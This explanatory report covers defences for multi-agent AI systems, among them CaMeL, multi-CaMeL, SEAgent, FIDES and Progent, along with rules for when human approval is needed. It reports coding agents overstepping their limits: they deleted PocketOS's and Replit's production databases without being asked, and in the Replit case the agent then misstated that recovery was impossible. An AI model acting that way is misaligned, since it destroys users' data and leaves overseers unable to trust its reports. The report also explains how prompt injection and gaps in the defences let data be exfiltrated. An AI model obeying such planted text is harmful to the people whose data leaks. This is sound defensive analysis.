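Policies depend on correct labels, but a value can reveal a secret without being computed from it. Suppose a program sends an email only if Ana's account holds more than €10,000. The email's arrival reveals that the balance is above that amount, even if the text doesn't mention it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which checks its proofs by computer, finds that labels that follow data but ignore such conditions cannot protect every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tracks conditions, but the paper does not model that mode.

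Garby and colleagues found a leak that remains even when CaMeL takes conditions into account. In a simplified example, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true and changes it to false only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, that change never runs, so the interpreter never labels the variable as secret. A later step can send an email if "rich" is true, and no policy will block it.

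CaMeL's labels do not cover the loop that corrects failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to guarantee where information can go. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

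The planning model never reads the mail, so an email alone cannot cause it to write a program that leaks data. The planner could still write one by accident, but an attacker who wanted it to do so would have to get text to the planner. Such text can reach the planner when several agents work together.

### When every agent uses CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. One agent could search a database of job applicants, and another could send chat messages and emails. A user asked the orchestrator to send a summary of all applicants to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

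The attack did not change the programs of the orchestrator or the database agent. The orchestrator's program inserted the summary, which included the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted text and added the email to its program. The applicants' data left the company even though every agent had followed its own rules.

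Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions about which plans agents can write, that any hierarchy of two or more such agents with a tool that returns untrusted data has this weakness. Some user request will let that data change an agent's plan. Separate copies of CaMeL can still block attacks that must change the plan of the agent that first reads the planted text. For example, they stopped the OMNI-LEAK attack, though the researchers ran it only five times.

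Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. That output has to be passed in the variables, which keep their labels and are hidden from the receiving agent's planning model. In Ana's system, the orchestrator would send the payment agent an instruction to pay the invoice in the variable "invoice", and would send the supplier and sum separately.

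Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked runs for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The unprotected rate varied widely between models, with 36.1% of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, although the researchers warn that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model itself.

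The protection also made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points, or 0.85 for the strongest two. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had expected little loss for most uses of an email assistant, because the steps rarely need to depend on what the emails contain. The professional tasks were different, but the results suggest the loss can be considerable even for strong models.

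The researchers set no data policies in any of these tests. Without policies, Multi-CaMeL would stop a forged email from adding a step to the payment agent's plan, but not from changing the payment amount. Values keep their labels when they pass between agents, so the payment agent's interpreter could apply a policy to that amount even though a different agent had read the email.

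## Can a policy check the path that led to an action?

Multi-CaMeL keeps tool output away from each agent's planning model, but a developer has to rebuild every agent to use it. Another defence leaves the agents as they are and records how information moves between them. When an agent tries to act, a program checks the path that led to the action and blocks the action if a rule forbids that path. In Ana's system, such a rule could keep a stranger's email from causing a payment, however many agents had passed its contents on.

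### Rules that no agent can change

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets system-wide rules that programs cannot change. With delegated tokens, a misled orchestrator can pass on more permissions than the task needs. A mandatory rule would restrict the payment agent regardless of which permissions the orchestrator had given it.

Ji and colleagues built a system of this kind called SEAgent. It is the defence that kept the front door locked in their smart-lock demonstration. They modelled its rules on SELinux, which does the same job for programs on the Linux operating system. The rules refer to labels instead of names, so if a company adds a second bank tool, it only has to label the tool for the existing rules to apply.

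Ji and colleagues gave five labels to each of 80 tools from an existing benchmark. Two of these tools closely resemble the ones in Ana's system.

| Label | Tool that reads mail | Tool that pays bills |
|---|---|---|
| What it works on | External service | External service |
| Type of action | Read | Execute |
| Sensitivity | High | High |
| Integrity of its results | Unfiltered | Trusted |
| Privacy of its results | Personal | General |

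"Unfiltered" means that the results may contain harmful text that nobody has checked. Agents have a label for integrity, and databases have labels for integrity and privacy. Because all labels are fixed in advance, the mail tool's results count as unfiltered even when the email comes from Ana's colleague.

### Tracing the Birch payment

SEAgent builds a graph for each request. Users, agents, tools and databases are its nodes, and every message, tool call or result adds an arrow from sender to receiver. One rule blocks any sensitive action that unfiltered outside material may have influenced. If A is a tool that an agent has already used and B is the tool it now wants to use, the rule is

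deny B if A → … → B, where

object(A) = external, integrity(A) = unfiltered,

action(B) ∈ {write, execute}, sensitivity(B) ∈ {moderate, high}.

For the forged Birch email, the graph grows as follows.

1. Ana's request adds an arrow from her to the orchestrator, which assigns the reader agent its part.
2. The reader agent calls the mail tool, and the result adds an arrow from the tool back to the agent.
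3. The reader agent reports to the orchestrator, which sends a task to the payment agent.
4. The payment agent tries to pay. SEAgent adds the bank tool to the graph and finds the path mail tool → reader agent → orchestrator → payment agent → bank tool.

The labels at both ends match the rule, so SEAgent blocks the call before the bank receives it. No model has to judge whether the email looks suspicious. Rewording the email would not help the attacker, because the path would be the same.

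It is unclear whether a star in a rule can stand for more than one node. The star represents whatever lies between A and B, and Ji and colleagues say that this covers indirect paths. But their printed algorithm compares a rule only with paths of the same length, which would limit a star to exactly one node. With that limit, the rule would stop a single agent that reads mail and pays bills, but it would miss the Birch payment, which passes through three agents. A company should test the rule on a chain of agents as long as its own.

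The graph lasts for one request. If SEAgent kept it longer, a web search in the morning would make an unrelated action in the afternoon look suspicious. If SEAgent cleared the graph but let the agents remember everything, the graph would have no record of a planted instruction to act "on the next request". SEAgent therefore clears both the graph and the agents' memory. A separate model then picks the earlier messages and results that the new request needs, and software restores them to both the agent's context and the graph. This model can only choose entries by number, so it cannot rewrite them.

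A shared file can still hide the path. If the payment agent looks up bank details that the reader agent saved locally a month earlier, the new graph starts at the file tool, which works on the local machine. The rule applies only to external sources, so it would allow the payment.

### Allow, deny or ask

A rule can allow an action, deny it or ask the user. SEAgent tries the most specific rules first and follows the first match. When SEAgent asks the user, it shows the path and a short explanation of the risk, and the user can refuse, allow the action once or always allow that pattern.

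SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, so a wrong label can keep a rule from applying without anyone noticing. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose the labels and people correct them. The two agreed closely overall, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance agreement, but the score for sensitivity was only 0.77. For example, the model gave low sensitivity to a tool that opens web pages, while the reviewers chose moderate because such a tool can lead to a phishing site. With the model's label, the rule above would not have applied.

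Permanent exceptions carry a different risk. When a user chooses "always allow", SEAgent writes a new rule for that path and gives it priority. Ji and colleagues describe this rule in terms of the path and do not mention the payee or amount. If the rule contains only the path, Ana's approval of a genuine invoice in October also covers a forged one in November. The exception could also permit an action that another rule forbids. If a payment depends on both an email and a poisoned database, SEAgent applies the email exception first and never checks the database rule.

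If users can override the rules, the rules are not fully mandatory. A company could disallow overrides for payments. The tests don't show how users would respond when asked whether to override a rule, because every rule tested denied an action instead of asking the user.

### How SEAgent performed

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT. They used AgentDojo to measure attacks and API-Bank, a benchmark with 52 tools and 214 tasks, to measure useful work. They rewrote the API-Bank tasks so that each was a single request.

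| Measure | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Correct steps, one tool | 70% | 54% | 75% |
| Correct steps, two tools | 79% | 37% | 71% |
| Correct steps, three or more tools | 63% | 37% | 68% |
| Harmless tasks flagged, by number of tools | None | 5%, 18%, 6% | 0%, 0%, 5% |
| Average time, by number of tools | 11, 10, 16 seconds | 22, 34, 64 seconds | 9, 11, 13 seconds |

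SEAgent also stopped every attack in a second benchmark, including the poisoned-database attacks that had got past IsolateGPT. In that benchmark, its rules triggered about as often as attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, which suggests that the rules, rather than the model's own caution, blocked the attacks.

The 5% in the table is only two false alarms. In both, an agent had read Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also let an attacker's edit through.

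The results were less favourable with SEAgent's memory component switched on. On the original API-Bank dialogues, SEAgent got 50% of the steps right in two-tool tasks, against 74% for the unprotected agent. It did slightly better than the unprotected agent on the other tasks. SEAgent used about a third more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and took roughly three times as long on tasks with one or two tools. Ji and colleagues attribute these increases largely to the short conversations, which leave the memory component little to save.

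In longer conversations between several agents on simulated travel and mortgage tasks, SEAgent used 32% and 39% fewer tokens, respectively, than agents that kept their whole history, and it reached at least as many of the overall goals. But the tools in these tasks had no labels, so the researchers did not enforce any rules. The results therefore cover only the memory component and don't show how many legitimate handovers between agents the rules would have blocked. The smart-lock case is the only evidence that SEAgent stops confused deputies.

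The results also assume that the tools come from a trustworthy supplier and behave as described. A mail tool that secretly forwarded messages would appear in the graph as an ordinary read. The results further assume that agents exceed their permissions only when an attacker prompts them to, but the assistant in Vuppala's anecdote exceeded its permissions after a tester mentioned a deadline. The path ran from the user to the assistant to the permissions tool, with no unfiltered source, so the rule against planted instructions would not have matched it.

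### When the rule blocks the genuine invoice

The rule that stops the forged Birch email also stops the real one, because both invoices arrive by email and lead to a payment, so their graphs are identical. The rule forbids paying a bill that arrived by email, even though Ana asked for that.

SEAgent's low rate of false alarms is little evidence about this problem, because Ji and colleagues measured attacks and useful work on different tasks. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured both on AgentDojo in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. They first gave an ordinary agent a similar rule, which blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted data. They then tested FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft to lose less useful work. The table shows the tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking. All three agents ran on GPT-4o.

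| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Because of the rules, the ordinary agent failed more than half of its banking tasks, many of which involve reading a file and following its instructions. The rules did not reduce its success on travel tasks, because most of the tools for those tasks could still run after the agent had read untrusted data, as long as no private data leaked.

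One way for Ana's company to resolve the conflict is to write an exception that allows payments based on email if the account number is on the supplier list. SEAgent's rules can do this because they can match patterns in a tool's arguments, but someone has to update the rule whenever a supplier changes banks. The exception also doesn't check the amount or whether the company owes the money.

The company could instead ask suppliers to upload invoices to a portal that requires a login, and label the tool that reads the portal as trusted. This keeps out strangers who can only send email. But uploading takes suppliers more time, and the rule would no longer be applied to invoices uploaded by a dishonest supplier or by someone who stole a supplier's password.

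A third option is to change the rule from "deny" to "ask". Ana would then have to approve or reject every payment, because every invoice arrives by email. The rule doesn't help her tell genuine invoices from forged ones, so the protection depends on how carefully she checks them.

### Labelling the data instead of the tool

FIDES makes finer distinctions because it labels individual pieces of data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that FIDES, like CaMeL, uses the two-model pattern. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read it. For example, if Ana and the director may read one file, and Ana and the bookkeeper may read another, only Ana may read a summary of both.

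FIDES applies two basic rules. A consequential action must be based only on trusted data, and information may go only to people who are allowed to read it. To keep the planning model's context trusted, FIDES hides untrusted results in variables. The model can open a variable if it needs to, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the first rule restricts what it can do next.

As a compromise, a policy can accept a restricted answer from the model that reads the hidden text. If the answer must be yes or no, for example, an attacker who controls it controls only one bit. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of the version they tested because few of the benchmark's tasks needed them.

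For the Birch payment, a company using FIDES could require the account number to come from the trusted supplier list but accept the amount from the email. As with CaMeL, this rule would stop a payment to a stranger's account but not a payment for a false amount.

FIDES stopped every attack when its rules were on, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without rules. That result depends partly on the researchers' judgement, because they reviewed the successes AgentDojo had counted and excluded some of them, including cases where the policy permitted what the attacker wanted, such as a Slack message without a link.

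The protection reduced the share of tasks completed, averaged over the four groups, from 84% for the ordinary agent without rules to about 50% for FIDES. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent was subject to the same rules. A stronger model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

### Rules written for each task

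SEAgent's rules stay the same whatever Ana asks for. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the rules for each request and revises them as the task proceeds. The rules specify which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. Unlike SEAgent, Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

A model that writes rules can also be misled, so an ordinary program called an SMT solver compares the logical conditions in each revised policy with those in the old one. A revision that allows only calls the old policy already allowed takes effect at once. Any other revision needs approval. Depending on the settings, a person decides, or Progent automatically accepts or refuses all such revisions.

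In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so someone has to approve permission for the agent to read mail and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the policy narrows to that account without approval. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Sending email would be a new permission, so the solver flags it even if the planted text has manipulated the model that writes the policy.

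Shi and colleagues report that 39.9% of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded without Progent and 1.0% succeeded with it. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent did little harm to useful work on either benchmark, and only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

Narrowing a policy can still cause harm. Suppose the first policy for Ana's request allows payments of up to €500 to approved suppliers. After the agent reads the forged email, the policy may narrow to a single payment of €490 to Birch. The solver accepts this automatically because €490 is below €500, even though the payment is €70 too high. If the first policy instead allows no payments, every invoice requires an expansion, and Ana is back to approving each one.

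*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that text planted in a tool's result may cause an update to loosen them. The solver compares each new policy with the previous one, which addresses the second objection if somebody reviews the expansions properly. The first objection remains, because this comparison can't show whether either policy matches what Ana wanted.

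### Three payments of €450

Surapani and colleagues distinguish checks based on a single call from checks that also depend on what came before it. SEAgent and FIDES both use earlier steps, so they can stop an agent from emailing out a confidential file it has just read. Quantities that add up over several calls are a different problem.

Suppose the payment agent makes three payments of €450. Each is below Ana's limit of €500, but together they total €1,350. A check on each payment's amount passes all three. A check on the path doesn't help either, because the third payment took the same route as the first.

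SEAgent's rule language can test whether a label has a certain value or an argument fits a text pattern, but it cannot add numbers. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could easily be extended to record past actions and check conditions over the whole sequence, though they tested only rules about the latest action.

A running total is simple to define. If the agent has already paid a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ within some period and L is the limit for that period, the next payment aₙ may go ahead only if

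aₙ ≤ 500 and a₁ + … + aₙ ≤ L.

A policy that limits total payments to €1,000 allows the first two payments of €450 and refuses the third. It is harder to decide which payments to count together. If the limit applies to each supplier separately, an attacker can spread the payments across three suppliers. If it applies to each day, an agent can pay the rest tomorrow. If each agent keeps its own total, two agents can each spend the full amount. The bank or another shared component therefore has to keep the total and add each payment to it before releasing the money, so that two simultaneous requests cannot both use the last €100.

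A limit on total spending can also hold up legitimate payments. Ana's limit applies to each payment, so three genuine invoices for €450 each in one month break no rule, but a monthly limit of €1,000 would hold up the third. To set a sensible monthly limit, the company has to know what it normally spends.

Information can also accumulate, and limits on this are harder to define. Surapani and colleagues compare it to an old database problem, in which someone combines harmless answers to work out a protected fact. If one answer gives the total salaries of ten employees and another gives the total for nine of them, the difference is the tenth person's salary. An agent allowed to read calendars, locations, emails and contacts can combine them to draw similar conclusions. Surapani and colleagues list possible remedies, such as limits on the number of queries, but regard none as settled. A strict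 limit on combining sources would also prevent much of the work people use such an agent for.

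## Which actions should wait for a person's approval?

If every action prompted by an email needed approval, Ana would have to approve all her payments. Each request takes her time, and people who receive too many requests tend to approve them out of habit. Her company therefore has to choose which actions are worth an interruption. Six cyber security agencies from five countries recommend in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that a system's designers or operators make this choice, never the agents themselves. An agent that has misjudged an action may also misjudge whether it needs to ask.

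### Five questions about an action

The agencies advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood of error and reversibility. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital industries, uses similar factors. Five questions cover most of what matters for agents that share a task.

Whether an action should wait for approval depends partly on whether someone can undo it. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can rebook it, but nobody can recall an email that a supplier has read. Some actions are only partly reversible. For example, a company can withdraw an agent's access to a mailbox but can't take back information that has already left the mailbox.

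The case for requiring a person's approval is stronger when an action could cause a large loss, or when the loss would fall on outsiders. Customers and suppliers did not choose to rely on the agent, and they may have no way to notice or correct its mistake.

An action that changes permissions should wait for a person's approval. A wrong payment costs money once, but a wrong grant of access can lead to many later actions that will all look authorised.

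Did untrusted content prompt the action? If so, a stranger may have chosen it, which makes an error more likely.

| Action | Can it be undone? | Possible loss | Affects outsiders? | Changes permissions? | Prompted by untrusted content? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply to Birch | Yes | None until someone sends it | No | No | Yes | No |
| Correct a ledger entry, with old versions kept | Yes | Small | No | No | Often | No, but check a sample later |
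| Send a reply to Birch | No | Leaked data, unwanted promises | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, unless the text is a fixed template |
| Pay Birch €420 at its listed account | Partly | €420 | Yes | No | Yes | No, if the sum matches a purchase order |
| Pay a new payee | Rarely | Up to €500 each time | Yes | Yes, if it joins the supplier list | Yes | Yes, after a check outside the email |
| Pay a €620 invoice | Partly | €620 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by someone with a higher limit than Ana |
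| Give another agent access to the bank | The access, but not its use | Whatever the account allows | Possibly | Yes | It should not be | Yes, by an administrator |
| Delete a production database | Only from a separate backup | Possibly the whole business | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes, by two people |

(A production database is the live one that a business and its customers depend on.)

IMDA lists payments, permanent deletions and messages among the irreversible actions that may need approval. If every payment needed approval, Ana would have to approve all of her invoices herself. But IMDA also describes agents that ask for approval only when a payment is above a set amount, and it lets users choose that amount. In the table, the €420 payment can go ahead without Ana because ordinary software has already checked the account and the sum. Without those checks, the payment should go to her for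 approval.

An agent that reads a file containing a credential may gain the ability to do much more than read. Many products still let agents read files without approval. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which by default reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, run commands or contact a website. Keeping credentials out of the files an agent can open protects better than asking a person about every file.

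Some actions are better left to people altogether. Dayos, a company that automates business software, scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. According to IMDA, its agent resolves about 60% of requests without an engineer and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

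### A rule for when to ask

These questions can conflict, as when a loss is large but easy to reverse. A simple calculation helps to weigh them. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and r the share of the loss that the company can recover. If the action runs without approval, the expected loss is

p × L × (1 − r).

Let d be the chance that a reviewer notices the error, and c the cost of asking, including the delay. With approval, the errors that the reviewer misses still cause losses, so the expected cost is

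p × L × (1 − r) × (1 − d) + c.

Asking is worthwhile when the second figure is lower than the first, which means when

p × L × (1 − r) × d > c.

The left side is the value of asking. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from measurements.

| Action | p | L | r | d | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete data that has no backup | 1% | €10,000 | 0 | 0.5 | €50.00 |
| Delete the same data, with a good backup | 1% | €10,000 | 0.99 | 0.5 | €0.50 |
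| Pay Birch €420 at its listed account | 1% | €420 | 0.9 | 0.5 | €0.21 |
| Pay €420 to a new account, after Ana phones Birch | 5% | €420 | 0 | 0.8 | €16.80 |
| Pay €420 to a new account, when Ana sees only the email | 5% | €420 | 0 | 0.05 | €1.05 |

If asking costs €2, the company should ask about the first deletion but not the second. It should also ask about the new account if Ana phones Birch on a number she already has. That call costs more than a click, but it is worth making if it costs less than €16.80.

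The last row shows a weakness of the rule. The payment is as risky as the one above it, but asking Ana has little value because she has nothing to compare the email with. The rule only compares asking with letting the action run, so a low value for d can make a dangerous action seem not to need approval. Here the company should refuse the payment or find a better check.

The rule also works badly for catastrophic losses. Suppose a mistake has a one in 100,000 chance of costing the company its entire savings of €200,000. The expected loss is €2, so if a reviewer notices half of such errors, asking is worth only €1. Few owners would risk bankruptcy to save the cost of one question. A chance of one in 100,000 is also very hard to tell from one in 1,000, which would make asking worth €100. Some losses, such as an injury or the exposure of medical records, have no agreed monetary value. For actions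 that risk such losses, a company should require approval whatever the result of the calculation, or not let agents take them.

An attacker can make an estimate of p unreliable, because the chance that an invoice is false may rise from 1% in an ordinary month to close to 100% once a criminal has found wording that works. The rule also covers only one action at a time, so the company has to apply it to related actions as a group. If the company counts only its own losses in L, it will ask for approval too rarely when an action mainly harms others.

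### How a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives this sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

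1. A coding agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing. It found a credential that did not match.
2. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a Railway token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
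4. It sent Railway a single request with that token. Railway deleted the volume at once, and the volume contained the production database.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and reconstructed newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data after Crane wrote his account, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and Tom's Hardware reports in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

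The two sides disagree about how far Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that they cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says the token in this case covered the customer's whole account, but that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

A narrower token of that kind might not have helped. One limited to staging could not have deleted a production volume, but the token was for managing domains, and if those belonged to the live service, it needed access to production. Abdelwahab describes these limits in terms of where a token works, not which operations it allows, so a token for the right project might still have been able to delete its database. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Railway did offer finer-grained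 permissions through OAuth, but designed them for outside apps that act for a user.

| Control | Likely effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
| Token limited to the staging environment | Prevents it, but may also prevent the domain work |
| Token limited to changing domains | Prevents it |
| Approval by a person, required by Railway | Prevents it if the request makes clear that the volume is in production |
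| Deletion delayed by 48 hours | Allows PocketOS to cancel it |
| Backup that the same request cannot delete | Doesn't prevent it, but shortens the recovery |

The 48-hour delay would probably have been enough, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. Railway's dashboard already had such a delay, but the programming interface that the agent used did not. The company has since added it. A safeguard has to cover every route to an action, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation implies, and an agent with a command line can use routes that people rarely take.

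For the same reason, it matters where an approval check is placed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes approval checkpoints as part of the harness, its term for the host program. A harness might recognise a tool named "delete volume" and pause for approval, but this agent used a general command for sending web requests, which developers often approve in advance for harmless tasks such as fetching documentation. Railway was better placed to request approval, because every deletion has to pass through its systems. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name, but an agent could do that too. His other suggestion, confirmation by text message or email, works only if the agent cannot read the messages.

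Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. The confession isn't good evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards and had no reliable record of what caused its earlier output. But Crane confirms that the quoted rule is consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's. The rule was only text in the model's instructions, and nothing enforced it.

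### The Replit deletion of 2025

A similar case occurred nine months earlier. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user, Jason Lemkin, had declared the freeze, but no technical control stopped the agent from making changes.

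Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was starting to separate development and production databases automatically. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that he also promised to make code freezes effective. With separate databases, an agent working on new code has no access to the live data, so it can delete a table without asking anyone. An approval step would have been weaker, because Lemkin would have had to notice which database each command affected.

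The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. The restoration worked, according to the posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. An agent's estimate of whether an action is reversible is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to ask for approval. The estimate of r in the decision rule should come from a tested backup.

### Legal duties and official advice

Of the main documents on human oversight of agents, only the European Union's AI Act creates legal duties. Its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

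Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action before it runs. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, is an exception. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration and border control.

These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them through an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and assessing a person's credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Paying suppliers' invoices is not on the list, so Article 14 would probably not cover Ana's system even then. The article would probably cover an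 agent that ranks job applicants in the EU. IMDA describes one such product, from the company X0PA, in which recruiters still approve the shortlist and the final choice.

| Document | Status | Actions that need a person's decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with duties from December 2027 | No general list; two people for remote biometric identification |
| Guidance from six cyber security agencies | Advice | High-impact actions and those where errors are costly, such as system resets, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records |
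| Singapore's framework | Advice | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and any that the user selects |
| OWASP's list for agentic applications | Professional advice | High-impact or destructive uses of tools |

The agencies published their guidance on 1 May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). The guidance goes further than the other documents by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under this advice, approval stops an agent from moving beyond such a task but doesn't make a high-risk task suitable for an agent. A cautious reader could conclude that Ana's company should not let an agent use the bank at all. The agencies also single out requests to delete logs, which should wait for a person's review because an agent that can erase its own records can hide its other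 mistakes.

Singapore's framework is less restrictive about using agents in sensitive work and more specific about approvals. It treats unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median, as a reason to ask for approval. This can catch actions that nobody thought to put on a list. IMDA also recommends refusing an action when the approver is unreachable or no approval policy covers it. If the orchestrator finds a new payee at night, the payment waits until Ana is awake to approve it.

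The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, instead ranks risks, including tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges, and suggests ways to reduce them. The list helps a company find actions that could go wrong, but the company still has to estimate its own potential loss. None of the three advisory documents is binding in itself, though a contract or regulator may require a company to follow one. Other laws, such as those on payments and data protection, apply whether or not an agent is involved.

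### Separation of duties and two-person approval

An approval adds little if the approver also wanted or prepared the action. Separation of duties applies Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege to a company's procedures, so that no one can complete a sensitive process alone. In many companies, the employee who enters a new supplier's bank details is not allowed to release payments to that supplier.

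The six agencies recommend giving agents distinct roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". The three agents in Ana's system closely match these examples, but they do not provide separation of duties because all three rely on the same email. Separation of duties would require someone to obtain the account number independently.

The agencies advise having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. This advice has the same problem, because approving agents that use the same model or read the same report may all make the same mistake. A second agent is more useful if it checks different evidence, such as the purchase order.

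The lowest tier of Dayos's system includes password resets and access requests. The agent proposes a solution, and the user confirms it or objects, so the person who wants access is also the one who confirms it. Dayos considers these requests fully reversible and audits a sample of them later. But if someone has read a confidential file, an audit can't undo that, and the case study mentions no check by the file's owner. Permission changes are in the tier that the agent may not touch, but IMDA doesn't explain how they differ from access requests.

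Two-person approval requires two people to agree to the same action. If each notices an error with probability d, and they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − (1 − d)².

With d = 0.5, this is 0.75. For the deletion without a backup, the first reviewer prevents an expected loss of €50 and the second prevents another €25, still far more than the €2 cost of asking. But if both look at the same unclear message, they may miss the same errors, and the second approval may add almost nothing. Each may also assume the other has checked carefully. Two-person approval therefore best suits rare and serious actions, such as deleting a production database or raising a payment limit, for which both people can take the time to examine separate evidence.

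### Undo, delay, spending limits and trial runs

Making an action reversible can reduce the expected loss more than asking a person to approve it. In the example of the €10,000 deletion, the expected loss is €100 if nobody checks. Asking reduces this to €50 and costs another €2. A backup that recovers 99% of the loss reduces the €100 to €1, whether or not anyone is paying attention. The backup also costs money, but a company can spread that cost over thousands of actions. The credential the agent uses for the deletion must not also let it delete the backup, and someone has to test that the backup works.

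A delay gives people time to object without requiring them to approve. Ana's bank could hold the first payment to any new account for 24 hours and send her a message, so she would have to act only if something was wrong. This saves her time when most actions are correct, but her silence is weaker evidence than approval because she may be ill or overlook the message. A delay is also suitable only when waiting does no harm, so it would be a poor choice for an agent that blocks attacks on a computer network.

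A limit on total spending reduces L directly, because a successful attack can cost no more than the limit before a person has to review it. Limits can also apply to other quantities, such as the number of records an agent may delete or the number of people it may email in an hour. These limits do not help when a single small action causes the harm, such as sending one password to a stranger.

In a trial run, the agent carries out its plan on a copy, or the software lists what would change without changing it. Railway's dashboard similarly collects proposed changes and applies them only when the user deploys them. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's agent submits all destructive operations for review in this way. Reviewing the complete list once can replace many separate approval requests and reveal effects that are not visible in any single step, such as two payments of €310 for one invoice.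 But the real run can differ from the trial if the data changes in between or the agent chooses its steps again. The system should therefore carry out exactly the changes the person reviewed, and request approval again if any of them changes.

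## When does a person's approval actually constrain an agent?

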